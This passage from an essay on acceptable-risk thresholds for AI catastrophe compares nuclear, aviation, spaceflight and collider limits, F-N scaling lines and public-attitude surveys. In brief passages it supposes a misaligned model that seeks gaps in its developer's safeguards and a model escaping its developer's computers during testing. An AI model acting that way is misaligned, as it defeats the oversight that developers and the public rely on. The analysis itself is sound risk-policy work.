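| Source of harm covered by the limits | Accidents, misuse, models acting against their developers | Weak: accidents | Weak: accidents | Weak: side effects and impurities | Partial: some rules also cover fraud |
| Learning from small failures | Limited, and some failures are hidden | Weak: investigators study each crash | Partial: many minor faults, few severe accidents | Weak: doctors report side effects | Partial: a crisis every 20 to 25 years |
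| Generality | Almost any mental task | Weak: transport | Weak: mainly electricity | Weak: one drug for named conditions | Partial: serves the whole economy |

Aviation, which Axios and many others cite first, matches AI poorly on every row, and so does medicine. Nuclear power and finance match better, with finance slightly ahead on a simple count of the ratings. But finance sets no limits on deaths, so it can't supply the standard, however well it matches on the other rows. Nuclear power is the best of the four as a source for a numerical standard, though it closely resembles AI on only one feature.

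Most of the differences between AI and nuclear power are reasons to set a stricter limit for AI. An AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a reactor accident, would be harder to reverse, and might come with less warning. An analyst can therefore use a nuclear limit on deaths as an upper bound for AI without claiming that the two technologies are alike. AI's generality might be a reason for a looser limit, because a technology with many uses may bring larger benefits, which could justify more risk.

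The ratings would change for a different harm. Finance would be a much closer match for AI-assisted fraud, and aviation's standard is the obvious one for an AI system that flies an airliner.

### Accidents and attacks

The source of harm affects whether the numbers measure the same thing. The NRC's 1986 safety goals leave out sabotage because the agency had no basis for measuring the risk. The FAA's figures for aircraft failures also leave out sabotage.

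Both industries deal with attackers by other means. The NRC describes the armed force that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and stages mock attacks to test them. Aviation authorities screen passengers and require reinforced cockpit doors. These are requirements to withstand a given attack, and none specifies how probable a successful attack may be.

Engineers treat attacks separately from accidents because attacks are not random. Suppose a program receives a million random inputs per day and has a flaw that only one input in a billion will trigger. These inputs will trigger the flaw about once every three years. But an attacker who finds the right input can trigger it on the first attempt and again every minute, so the one-in-a-billion figure cannot be used to estimate the risk from attacks.

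Much of the AI risk discussed in public is misuse, such as criminals breaking into computers or terrorists making a pathogen. Comparing an AI estimate that includes misuse with a nuclear limit makes AI look worse than it should, because the nuclear figure doesn't include terrorism. One remedy is to split the AI estimate and compare only the risk from accidents. If a 10% risk over ten years consisted of 4 points from misuse and 6 from accidents, the accident risk would be about 0.6% per year, still some 60 times the British limit for members of the public.

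Accidents and misuse are harder to tell apart when a model pursues aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor call this case misalignment and put it in a separate category. No user intends the harm, but the system is working as designed or commanded, and the fault lies in the design or the command. If such a model were capable enough, it might search for gaps in its developer's safeguards as a human attacker would. The developer would then learn very little from failure rates measured on random faults, even though a lawyer might call the result an accident.

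There is also a case for not splitting the estimate. Death is the same harm whether a terrorist's pathogen or a leak causes it, so a limit on individual risk could reasonably cover every cause. But then the nuclear industry would have to meet the limit with terrorism included, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Holding AI to existing safety thresholds

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the standards for AI in critical systems already exist. Their paper, which is mainly about military uses, says that defence and safety-critical systems must meet established risk thresholds and that foundation models (large general-purpose models) are not exempt. They trace these thresholds to Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of 1 death per 10,000 people per year and a much lower design target. They quote the target both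 as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths per million people, but the second figure is ten times the first.

Safety integrity levels, or SILs, are an example of a threshold that engineers can test against. A SIL limits how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. SIL 1, the most lenient, allows failure in up to 10% of cases, and SIL 4, the strictest, allows it in at most 0.01%.

Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once a year and will explode unless something shuts it down. If the regulator allows one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown system must fail no more than once in every 5,000 overheatings, or 0.02% of the time, which falls within SIL 3. A human operator watching the temperature gauge might miss 1 overheating in 100. An AI model that missed 1 in 200 would miss half as many as the operator but still fail 25 times as often as the regulator allows.

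Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard for AI. They point out that the older thresholds applied to systems whose work people could not do, so nobody based them on human performance. AI also fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. If many sites used copies of one model, the copies could fail together, as linked banks can.

One objection to this part of their argument is that if AI drivers killed half as many people as human drivers, a regulator who banned them for missing a stricter threshold would cause more deaths. Khlaaf and West reply that research on autonomous driving has found comparisons with humans to be flawed and misleading, and that companies have used them to excuse unreliable systems. That is a good reason to demand better data, but it doesn't show that the comparison would be wrong if the data were sound. Where people now do a dangerous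 job badly, human performance seems a relevant standard, though perhaps only as a minimum. It is much less relevant to a reactor's shutdown system, where the alternative is a better machine rather than a person.

A more serious limitation of existing thresholds as a standard for catastrophe is that they apply to a particular system in a particular setting, and a general-purpose model has no particular setting. Khlaaf and West conclude from this that developers should assess each use separately and not claim that a model is safe in general. Separate assessment works for a model that controls a power station, but it sets no limit for a chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen. Khlaaf and West class that as misuse, and so as outside the hazards that safety engineering traditionally covers. They regard extinction scenarios as speculative and want democratic bodies to agree on thresholds for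 AI, so they would probably not accept that they should fill this gap. An analyst who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously still has to look elsewhere for a standard.

### Treating AI like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor place AI among general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, that spread through the whole economy over decades. Factory owners took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to benefit much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

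On this view, asking for the acceptable risk of AI makes as little sense as asking for the acceptable risk of electricity. Regulators set separate rules for wiring, appliances and power stations rather than a limit on total deaths from electricity. AI would likewise have to meet the standards of each industry that uses it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this is already happening in aviation, where regulators have held AI to the existing standards. Regulators can add a rule when a new danger appears. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, they introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast.

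The two think nuclear power is a better analogy for AI accidents than nuclear weapons are. A careless reactor operator mostly harms its own country, so countries have little reason to compete by lowering safety standards.

For misuse, they take a different approach again and want the main defences placed where attacks arrive, in email filters and browsers, because a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials. They say that bioterrorism aided by AI is no more an "AI risk" than bioterrorism aided by the internet is an "internet risk". Under this approach, regulators may never set a numerical limit on a developer's contribution to the danger, because they would be overseeing laboratory suppliers and email providers instead.

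The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because AI can gain abilities that even its developers did not expect. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that slow adoption by organisations does not hold back attackers. But they think restricting models would gain only a few months, because rivals catch up quickly and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their precedent is vulnerability-finding software, which has long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Because defenders could use it too, computer systems became more secure.

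The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the underlying assumption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that building and deploying powerful AI also faces obstacles outside the system itself, which a better technical design would not remove.

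Much of this dispute depends on whether a catastrophe requires deployment. If AI can do great harm only after hospitals, banks and armies adopt it, regulators in each of those sectors can refuse to allow it. But if a model escaped from its developer's computers during testing, none of those regulators would have had a chance to stop it. The electricity comparison therefore offers reasonable standards for AI in ordinary use, but none for dangerous work inside an AI laboratory, which has no equivalent at an electricity company.

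### Activities that might have ended humanity

Some people compare AI with activities whose worst case was also the end of humanity, rather than with ordinary industries. Risk limits for aviation assume that after a crash there will still be people to investigate it, compensate the families and build better aircraft. The engineer writing for MIRI thinks AI poses a kind of risk that perhaps nobody has taken since the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

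In 1942, about eight physicists were working at Berkeley on the theory of nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into carbon and oxygen and release energy, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. According to Bethe, Emil Konopinski later confirmed the result with much better calculations, and the question was settled before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

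The famous number appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about a conversation with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck reported that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below 3 in a million. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes Buck as adding that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Horgan presents the number as an estimate rather than a limit, and gives it as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times lower.

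The 3 in a million may never have been a working limit. Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere. It would also be a strange coincidence if a physical calculation had come out just under the limit somebody had chosen for it.

Other accounts conflict about the timing. Jason Matheny, then director of the research centre CSET, repeated a story that Enrico Fermi had put the probability as high as 10% and that physicists did not show the disaster was impossible until after Trinity. Bethe remembered Fermi taking bets on it as a joke. The confusion may come from the formal report, which Konopinski, Teller and a colleague wrote in 1946, a year after the test. They found unlimited spread very unlikely, but they also noted "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" (quoted in Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history)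 and wanted further work.

If Compton did set the limit, it was not obviously cautious. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* multiplies it by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion to get an expected 7,000 deaths. With today's population it would be about 25,000, and neither figure counts future generations. Compton was also weighing the risk against a German atomic bomb, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

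A second case came in 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions between gold nuclei might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger. They argued that it was negligible, both on theoretical grounds and because cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A separate group reasoned that if collisions in space made such strangelets, astronomers would see more stars explode than they do, and from this derived an upper bound of 1 in 50 million on the probability of catastrophe.

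The physicist Adrian Kent objected that bounds like these were far too weak to be reassuring by themselves. With six billion people alive, a bound of 1 in 50 million allows an expected 120 deaths, and the Brookhaven team's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Nobody would approve a physics experiment that was expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that, to match the rules on radiation, the risk should be no higher than about 1 in a thousand trillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, even if future lives were given no value. He complained that nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk in advance. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous, since the theoretical arguments might still rule out a disaster.

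These cases resemble AI in the size of the possible harm, but there are only two, and they don't provide an agreed standard. The limit attributed to Compton is about three billion times as high as Kent's. In both cases, physicists could also assess the danger using established theory or evidence from natural collisions. There is no comparable theory for superintelligent AI, and there are no past superintelligences to observe.

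Someone who prefers this class can reply that its value lies in the procedure. Before the experiment, the physicists identified the disaster and worked out whether it could happen. Kent would add that the risk limit should be set first and that people with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. An AI developer could follow these steps without adopting anyone else's limit. Kent drew on radiation rules for his own limit, so even an analyst who rejects ordinary industries as a comparison for extinction risk may need them as a starting point.

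### Crewed spaceflight

A defender of AI development might look for an activity in which people accept unusually high risk, and crewed spaceflight is the clearest candidate. The MIRI essay gives NASA's limit as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The actual rate is worse, close to 1 in 100 for crewed launches overall. The space shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. By comparison, the essay estimates that the highest risk a well-run American refinery routinely accepts from one hazard is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death.

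NASA's limit applies to one mission, so it is most naturally compared with the chance that a one-time transition to superintelligence goes wrong. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is 27 times the limit, so by that estimate AI fails even the most lenient industry's standard. The choice of industry matters more under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%, which is almost exactly at NASA's limit but 100 times the American nuclear objective.

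The limit for astronauts is so high because they know the danger and volunteer for it. The FAA's limit for people on the ground during a commercial launch is 1 in a million, about 3,700 times lower. Nearly everyone an AI company might kill, apart from its own staff, is in the same position as the people on the ground.

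## Extending a threshold to deaths of millions or billions

Every industry's limits cover accidents far smaller than human extinction. HSE's criterion for industrial sites is a single point at 50 deaths. The Swiss limit for accidents with dangerous goods stops at 10,000 deaths, and the authorities in Hong Kong and Flanders rule out any accident that would kill more than 1,000 people. These figures come from the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. To extend such limits to 8 billion deaths, an analyst has to assume how the permitted frequency changes as the number of deaths grows. Three common assumptions give limits that differ by a factor of nearly 10¹⁷.

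### Three ways to scale a limit

The simplest approach applies the same limit to each person's risk, however many others would die in the same event. If 1 in a million per year is low enough for one neighbour of a chemical works, it is low enough for each of 8 billion people. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk from it equals its probability, and the permitted probability is also 1 in a million per year. Stanley and colleagues confirm that an individual limit does not change with the number of people exposed. They say a common mistake they have seen in industry is to believe that if 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the figure for ten people must be 1 in a million.

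An analyst can instead hold the expected number of deaths per year constant, so that an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. On an F-N graph with logarithmic scales, this limit is a straight line with a slope of −1. As Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, points out, a single accident has the same expected loss wherever it lies on such a line. HSE's criterion of 1 in 5,000 per year for 50 deaths allows 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01, expected deaths per year. The line through that point is F = 0.01/N, and for 8 billion deaths it gives

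F = 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year

or 1.25 in a trillion. HSE did not draw this line in its 2001 framework, but inspectors of major chemical sites later received instructions that assumed it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the 50-death point at a slope of −1 and put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region 100 times lower. On that lower line, the figure for extinction would be 1.25 in 100 trillion.

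Some countries demand more than proportional caution. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites is F = 0.001/N², so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times as rare, and the line has a slope of −2. For 8 billion deaths,

F = 0.001 ÷ (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year

The Dutch nuclear criterion is the same line in a different form. Koessler and colleagues quote it as 10⁻⁵/N² for 10 × N deaths, which is equivalent to 10⁻³/D² for D deaths. An analyst who overlooks the "10 ×" will get a limit 100 times too strict.

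### Why the answers are so far apart

The individual limit of 1 in a million per year allows a probability of extinction 800,000 times as high as HSE's extended line does. With 8 billion people exposed, the individual limit allows 8,000 expected deaths per year, while HSE's line allows 0.01. An individual limit lets expected deaths rise with the number of people exposed because its purpose is fairness, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes as a minimum level of safety for everyone. HSE's criterion limits the total risk one industrial site may pose to its neighbours, so it doesn't rise with the population.

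AI is a worldwide industry, so a defender of it could fairly argue for comparing it with many chemical works instead of a single site. Treating it as the equivalent of 10,000 works would raise the limit for extinction to 1.25 in 100 million per year, which is still 80 times stricter than the individual limit.

At 8 billion deaths, HSE's extended line is 80 billion times as lenient as the Dutch one. At one death it is only ten times as lenient, and the difference in slope accounts for the other factor of 8 billion. The Dutch line divides by N², which amounts to measuring harm by the square of the number of deaths. Ten deaths in one accident then count as much as 100 separate deaths, and each death in an extinction counts 8 billion times as much as a single separate death.

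The Netherlands also uses 1 in a million per year as its individual limit, so the full gap of 17 orders of magnitude is between two Dutch criteria. For an accident that kills everyone exposed to it, the two criteria set the same limit on annual probability at about 32 deaths. That is a realistic death toll for an industrial accident, and Dutch regulators had no reason to work out what their formula implied for 8 billion deaths.

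HSE values F-N curves partly because they allow comparisons with natural disasters, and such a comparison casts doubt on the Dutch figure for extinction. Suppose an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth once every 100 million years, and one in a thousand such impacts would kill every human. This natural risk of extinction would be 1 in 100 billion per year, which is eight times the limit on HSE's line and 640 billion times the limit on the Dutch line. A technology could exceed the Dutch limit a billion times over and still add less than 1% to this natural risk, which few people worry about.

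The published estimates of AI risk exceed both the individual limit of 1 in a million per year and the limit on HSE's line, but they exceed the second by far more. Hubinger's estimate of about 1 in 95 per year is roughly 10,000 times the individual limit and 8 billion times the limit on HSE's line. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 19,500 is about 50 times the individual limit and 40 million times the limit on HSE's line. The choice of scaling method matters more for an estimate of 1 in 100 million per year, which is a hundredth of the individual limit but 8,000 times the limit on HSE's line.

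### What regulators allow for 1,000 deaths

Regulators disagree widely even about accidents of a size they considered. The table applies some of the formulas in the Federal Railroad Administration survey to an accident with 1,000 deaths. Regulators reject an activity whose risk is above the upper limit and ask for little or no further risk reduction below the lower one.

| Criterion | Slope | Upper limit, per year | Lower limit, per year |
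|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | −1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| United States, fire-safety standard for liquefied gas plants | −1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Flanders, industrial sites | −2 | 1 in 100 million | none |
| Netherlands, industrial sites | −2 | 1 in a billion | none |
| Switzerland, industrial sites and road tunnels | −2 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

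Koessler and colleagues drew on this survey for their range of acceptable frequencies, from 1 in a million in Britain to 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland. The British figure appears to be a mistake. The survey gives Britain's lower limit as 0.0001/N, where N is the number of deaths, which is 1 in 10 million for 1,000 deaths. The two countries' lower limits therefore differ by a factor of 10,000, not 100,000, though their upper limits do differ by a factor of 100,000.

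Part of that difference comes from the slopes. The British upper limit for transport is 1,000 times the Swiss one for 10 deaths and 100,000 times for 1,000 deaths. Britain also applies its limit to a whole community beside a road, railway or port, while Switzerland applies its own to one installation or to 100 metres of road tunnel. A five-kilometre tunnel contains 50 such stretches, so its total risk can reach 50 times the Swiss limit for one stretch.

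Ehrhart and colleagues recommend that American railways carrying natural gas meet a single risk limit for the entire route. Under a limit per mile, a railway could impose more total risk by taking a longer route.

Hong Kong and Flanders don't have to choose a slope for the part of the limit line that covers the largest accidents, because they forbid those accidents. A similar ban on any risk of extinction from AI would require a developer to show that the probability is exactly zero. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that this may be impossible to prove, which is why many analysts extend their limit lines downwards instead of ending them with a ban.

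### Whether large accidents deserve extra caution

People tend to regard one crash that kills ten as worse than ten crashes that kill one person each, with good reason. A large accident can fill every hospital in a region and leave survivors without the neighbours and employers who would have helped them recover. Extra caution can also allow for error. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

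The main argument against extra caution about large accidents is that it can lead to more deaths on average. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. One would prevent an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years, which saves an average of one life per year. The other would prevent five separate deaths every year. A government that counts deaths equally chooses the second programme. If it instead measures harm by the square of the number of deaths in each accident, the first programme prevents an average of 1,000 units of harm per year and the second only five. The government would then choose the first programme, letting five people die each year to save an average of one. It would make the same choice even if the second programme prevented 900 separate deaths a year.

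Regulators have been inconsistent about giving extra weight to large accidents. HSE's inspectors had a measure that did so, but HSE told them to base their judgements on expected deaths instead, because research had questioned the weighting. The Dutch thesis *How safe is safe enough?* observes that the Netherlands gives large accidents extra weight in its criteria for industrial sites but weights every death equally in its cost-benefit analyses for flood defences. A flood can kill far more people than most industrial accidents, so one would expect the opposite from a country that was consistently averse to large disasters.

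The same thesis argues that pressing for uniform criteria on societal risk would "confuse equity and efficiency". Fairness is a reason to give everybody the same minimum protection, but less clearly a reason to give every industry the same F-N line, because large accidents may be much cheaper to prevent in one industry than in another.

The reasons for extra caution support a somewhat stricter limit for larger accidents, but probably not a slope of −2 over a very wide range. If the disruption from an accident with 1,000 deaths is as bad as the deaths, the total harm is double and the limit should be half as high. But a slope of −2 makes the limit for 1,000 deaths a thousand times stricter than a slope of −1 would, starting from the same limit for one death. The disruption would have to be 999 times as bad as the deaths to justify that.

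### Inconsistent verdicts from F-N lines

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) raised a more general objection, that using a limit line can lead to inconsistent judgments about the same risk. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the proof using the limit F = 1/N and two systems. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years, and the other has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Both are exactly at the limit, so each is just tolerable.

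Two systems together should have twice the allowance of one, so their combined limit is F = 2/N. Under a consistent method, the pair would be just tolerable, like each system alone, but it reaches at most 55% of its limit. Accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times per year, against a limit of 0.2, and those that kill 100 happen 0.01 times per year, against a limit of 0.02.

A company that owned both systems could exploit this by having them assessed as one. If both accidents became 1.8 times as frequent, each system would fail when assessed alone. The combined system would pass with 99% of the allowance used, although the danger to the public would be the same.

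A limit line can also pass the more dangerous of two plants and fail the safer one, because the result depends only on the point where a plant's curve is highest relative to the line. Under HSE's line, F = 0.01/N, the limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 10,000 per year. A plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 10,000, which gives 0.011 expected deaths per year. A second plant could have accidents of every size from 1 death to 1,000, with a curve that stays just below the line throughout. It passes, although its expected deaths are nearly 0.075 per year, almost seven times as many.

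Evans and Verlander would replace the lines with a rule that minimises expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. The rule leaves open whether 1,000 deaths together are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. A regulator who believes they are can give large accidents more weight when calculating the average, so the proof rules out only one way of applying that belief.

The proof also assumes that two systems may impose twice the risk of one. That is reasonable for two chemical works in different towns, but harder to accept for two AI companies that endanger the same 8 billion people. If one limit covered both companies together, neither could gain by merging. Someone would still have to divide the allowance between them, and compliance would still depend only on the worst point on the curve.

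### Whether extinction is only a larger number

An F-N line treats extinction simply as an accident with 8 billion deaths. RAND's researchers considered a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 alive. It causes almost as many deaths as extinction, so the permitted frequencies differ by only 0.01% on HSE's line and 0.02% on the Dutch one. But its survivors might rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. Anyone who thinks this difference is important needs a criterion that includes more than the number of deaths.

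In 2001, HSE listed the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly among the concerns that might call for extra weight, but said there were no generally agreed values for such weights. Zamalloa-Chion argues that people should tolerate much less risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing, because extinction allows no second chance. The American building standard that Zamalloa-Chion lists sets a target for sudden and widespread collapse of about 1 in 1.4 million per year for ordinary buildings and 1 in 10 million for hospitals. An extinction limit well below those figures would also be stricter than the 1 in a million that results from holding individual risk constant.

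Counting the people who would never be born is one way to include the loss of the future. At a steady population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, 100 million people are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, extinction would prevent about 100 trillion lives. Dividing HSE's 0.01 by that number gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 trillion (10⁻¹⁶) per year, about 12,500 times stricter than the limit based on present deaths alone. If humanity would otherwise last only 1,000 years, the limit is about 1 in 10 trillion per year.

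The result therefore depends heavily on a guess about how long humanity would otherwise survive. It also depends on the moral premise that preventing a life from starting is as bad as ending one, which many people reject. They can still think that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, because it would destroy everything that people now alive hope to leave behind, but that loss is even harder to quantify.

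Holding individual risk constant leaves out future people, because someone who has not been born has no yearly risk of death. Squaring the number of deaths does not represent them either. HSE's line would give the Dutch figure only if extinction meant the loss of 6.4 × 10²⁰ present and future lives. At 100 million births per year, that many people would take 6.4 trillion years to be born, more than a thousand times the remaining life of the Sun.

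### Limits for a thousand and a million deaths

Most of these difficulties are less severe for smaller catastrophes. California's SB 53 covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. For incidents that cause about 50 deaths, an analyst can use HSE's threshold of 1 in 5,000 per year without scaling it. For larger incidents, the table repeats the calculations for 1,000 and 1 million deaths.

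| Method | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual limit, same people always die | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Individual limit, victims random worldwide | 8 events per year | 1 in 125 | 1 in a million |
| HSE's line, 0.01/N | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1.25 in a trillion |
| Dutch line, 0.001/N² | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1.6 in 10²³ |

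The individual limit needs two rows because, for events short of extinction, each person's risk depends on who is exposed. If an explosion would kill the same 1,000 neighbours whenever it happened, each neighbour's risk equals the probability of the explosion. If an event would kill 1,000 people at random from the whole world, each person's risk is tiny, and the limit allows eight such events every year, which no regulator would accept.

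The two F-N lines differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 10 million at 1 million deaths. The figures for 1,000 deaths are fairly well supported, because several regulators set limits for accidents of that size. The figures for 1 million deaths are already extrapolations, because the Swiss line, the longest in the survey with a stated end, stops at 10,000 deaths.

At this scale, whether an AI model passes can depend on which limit is used. Suppose a model, with its safeguards in place, adds 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill a million people at random. Each person's added risk is about 1 in 80 million per year, which is 80 times lower than the individual limit. But the added chance of the pandemic is 10,000 times higher than HSE's line allows and 100 billion times higher than the Dutch line allows. HSE's line is the most defensible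 of the three here, because the individual limit would permit a pandemic of this size every 125 years on average, and the Dutch line would treat each of the million deaths as a million times worse than a death in an accident with one victim.

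## Allowing for benefits, consent and public attitudes

None of the limits in the last section depends on the benefits of the activity. HSE's upper limit, for example, rules out any chemical works that exceeds it, whatever the works makes. A defender of AI could therefore object that applying such a limit to AI ignores the economic growth and medical advances AI may bring. Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator should always weigh the benefits when deciding how much risk to allow from AI, but that a developer that exceeds the limit cannot use them as an excuse.

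The regulator then needs to know how much extra risk a given benefit justifies. Researchers have looked for an answer in people's behaviour and in surveys, and economists have tried to calculate one.

### Starr's estimates from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr reasoned that society balances a technology's benefits against its deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates of established technologies show roughly what people will accept. Starr estimated the risks and benefits of activities such as skiing, driving and flying, and drew three conclusions. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to judge other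 risks against the death rate from disease.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, recalculated the relationships from Starr's data. Starr's finding that accepted risk rises with the third power of benefit was based partly on miners' wages, which were higher where accidents were more common. But most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 per hour for this, the accepted risk rose in proportion to the remaining pay. For involuntary risks, Starr had only four data points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, which made their position on the graph arbitrary, so Otway and Cohen left them out and fitted a curve to the other three.

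| Relationship | Accepted risk rises with | Effect of doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's conclusion | third power of benefit | 8 times the risk |
| Miners, extra pay only | first power | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | power of 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | about the sixth power | 64 times |

The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross, so no constant ratio separates them. The data points are also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a value based on the industry's sales would be only about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that difference changes the acceptable risk from power stations by a factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were "excessively sensitive"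 to the assumptions, though they noted that Starr had added caveats that later users often dropped.

Regulators protect people more strictly from risks they have not chosen, but the difference ranges from a factor of ten, between the British public and workers, to a factor of about 3,700, between bystanders at an American rocket launch and astronauts. Starr's data cannot be used to determine how much stricter the public's limit should be.

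Starr's reasoning also does not hold for extinction risks. Drivers and governments could learn from early car crashes and demand safer cars, so today's road death rate may be some evidence of what people accept. Nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, so continued AI development is very weak evidence that society has accepted its risk.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested a different approach by asking people which risks they found acceptable. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013, using the answers of 75 Americans recruited online, and describe both surveys in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

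Participants first ranked the activities by either risk or benefit. They then said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable, and if not, how many times safer or riskier it could be.

| Judgement of the present risk | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 26% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 8% |

If people accepted the risks they lived with, as Starr assumed, most answers should have been in the middle row, but half of the 1978 answers were in the top row. The 2013 answers fit Starr's assumption better, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer or because the 1978 group was unusually concerned about the environment.

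The 2013 answers about particular industries also differ from what regulators require. On average, participants wanted cars to be five to eight times safer and nuclear power about two and a half times safer, but would have let commercial aviation become slightly riskier. This is a reason to be cautious about treating aviation's present safety as the minimum the public insists on, although 75 people are far too few to settle the matter.

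The surveys give little support to the idea that acceptable risk rises steeply with benefit. In 1978, acceptable risk was somewhat higher for activities that people considered more beneficial (correlations of 0.31 and 0.42). In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship.

Two groups of characteristics explained much of the variation in how people perceived risks. Slovic and colleagues called the first "dread", which covers risks that are catastrophic, often fatal, hard to control and frightening to think about. The second, unfamiliarity, covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. In 2013, participants rated nuclear power 5.3 out of 7 for dread and cars only 2.6, although cars kill far more people.

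AI catastrophe would probably score highly on both. This would help explain public alarm, but it isn't obviously a reason to tighten a limit. Dread partly reflects the number of possible deaths and the lack of control, so a regulator that had already adopted a stricter limit for large accidents and involuntary risks would count the same concerns twice if it tightened the limit again because of dread.

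### Polls about AI

Recent American polls provide no equivalent figure for AI, because pollsters mostly ask people what they expect or support instead of what probability of disaster they would accept. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that respondents saw both risks and benefits. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covered 2,000 adults' views on AI's benefits and risks, how likely various developments are, and how to govern AI.

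In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. These voters may not accept the risk, despite what the title suggests. They may think extinction is far off or that no politician can prevent it, and some may not have thought much about their answer. Inferring acceptance from their priorities repeats Starr's mistake of assuming that people want whatever they put up with.

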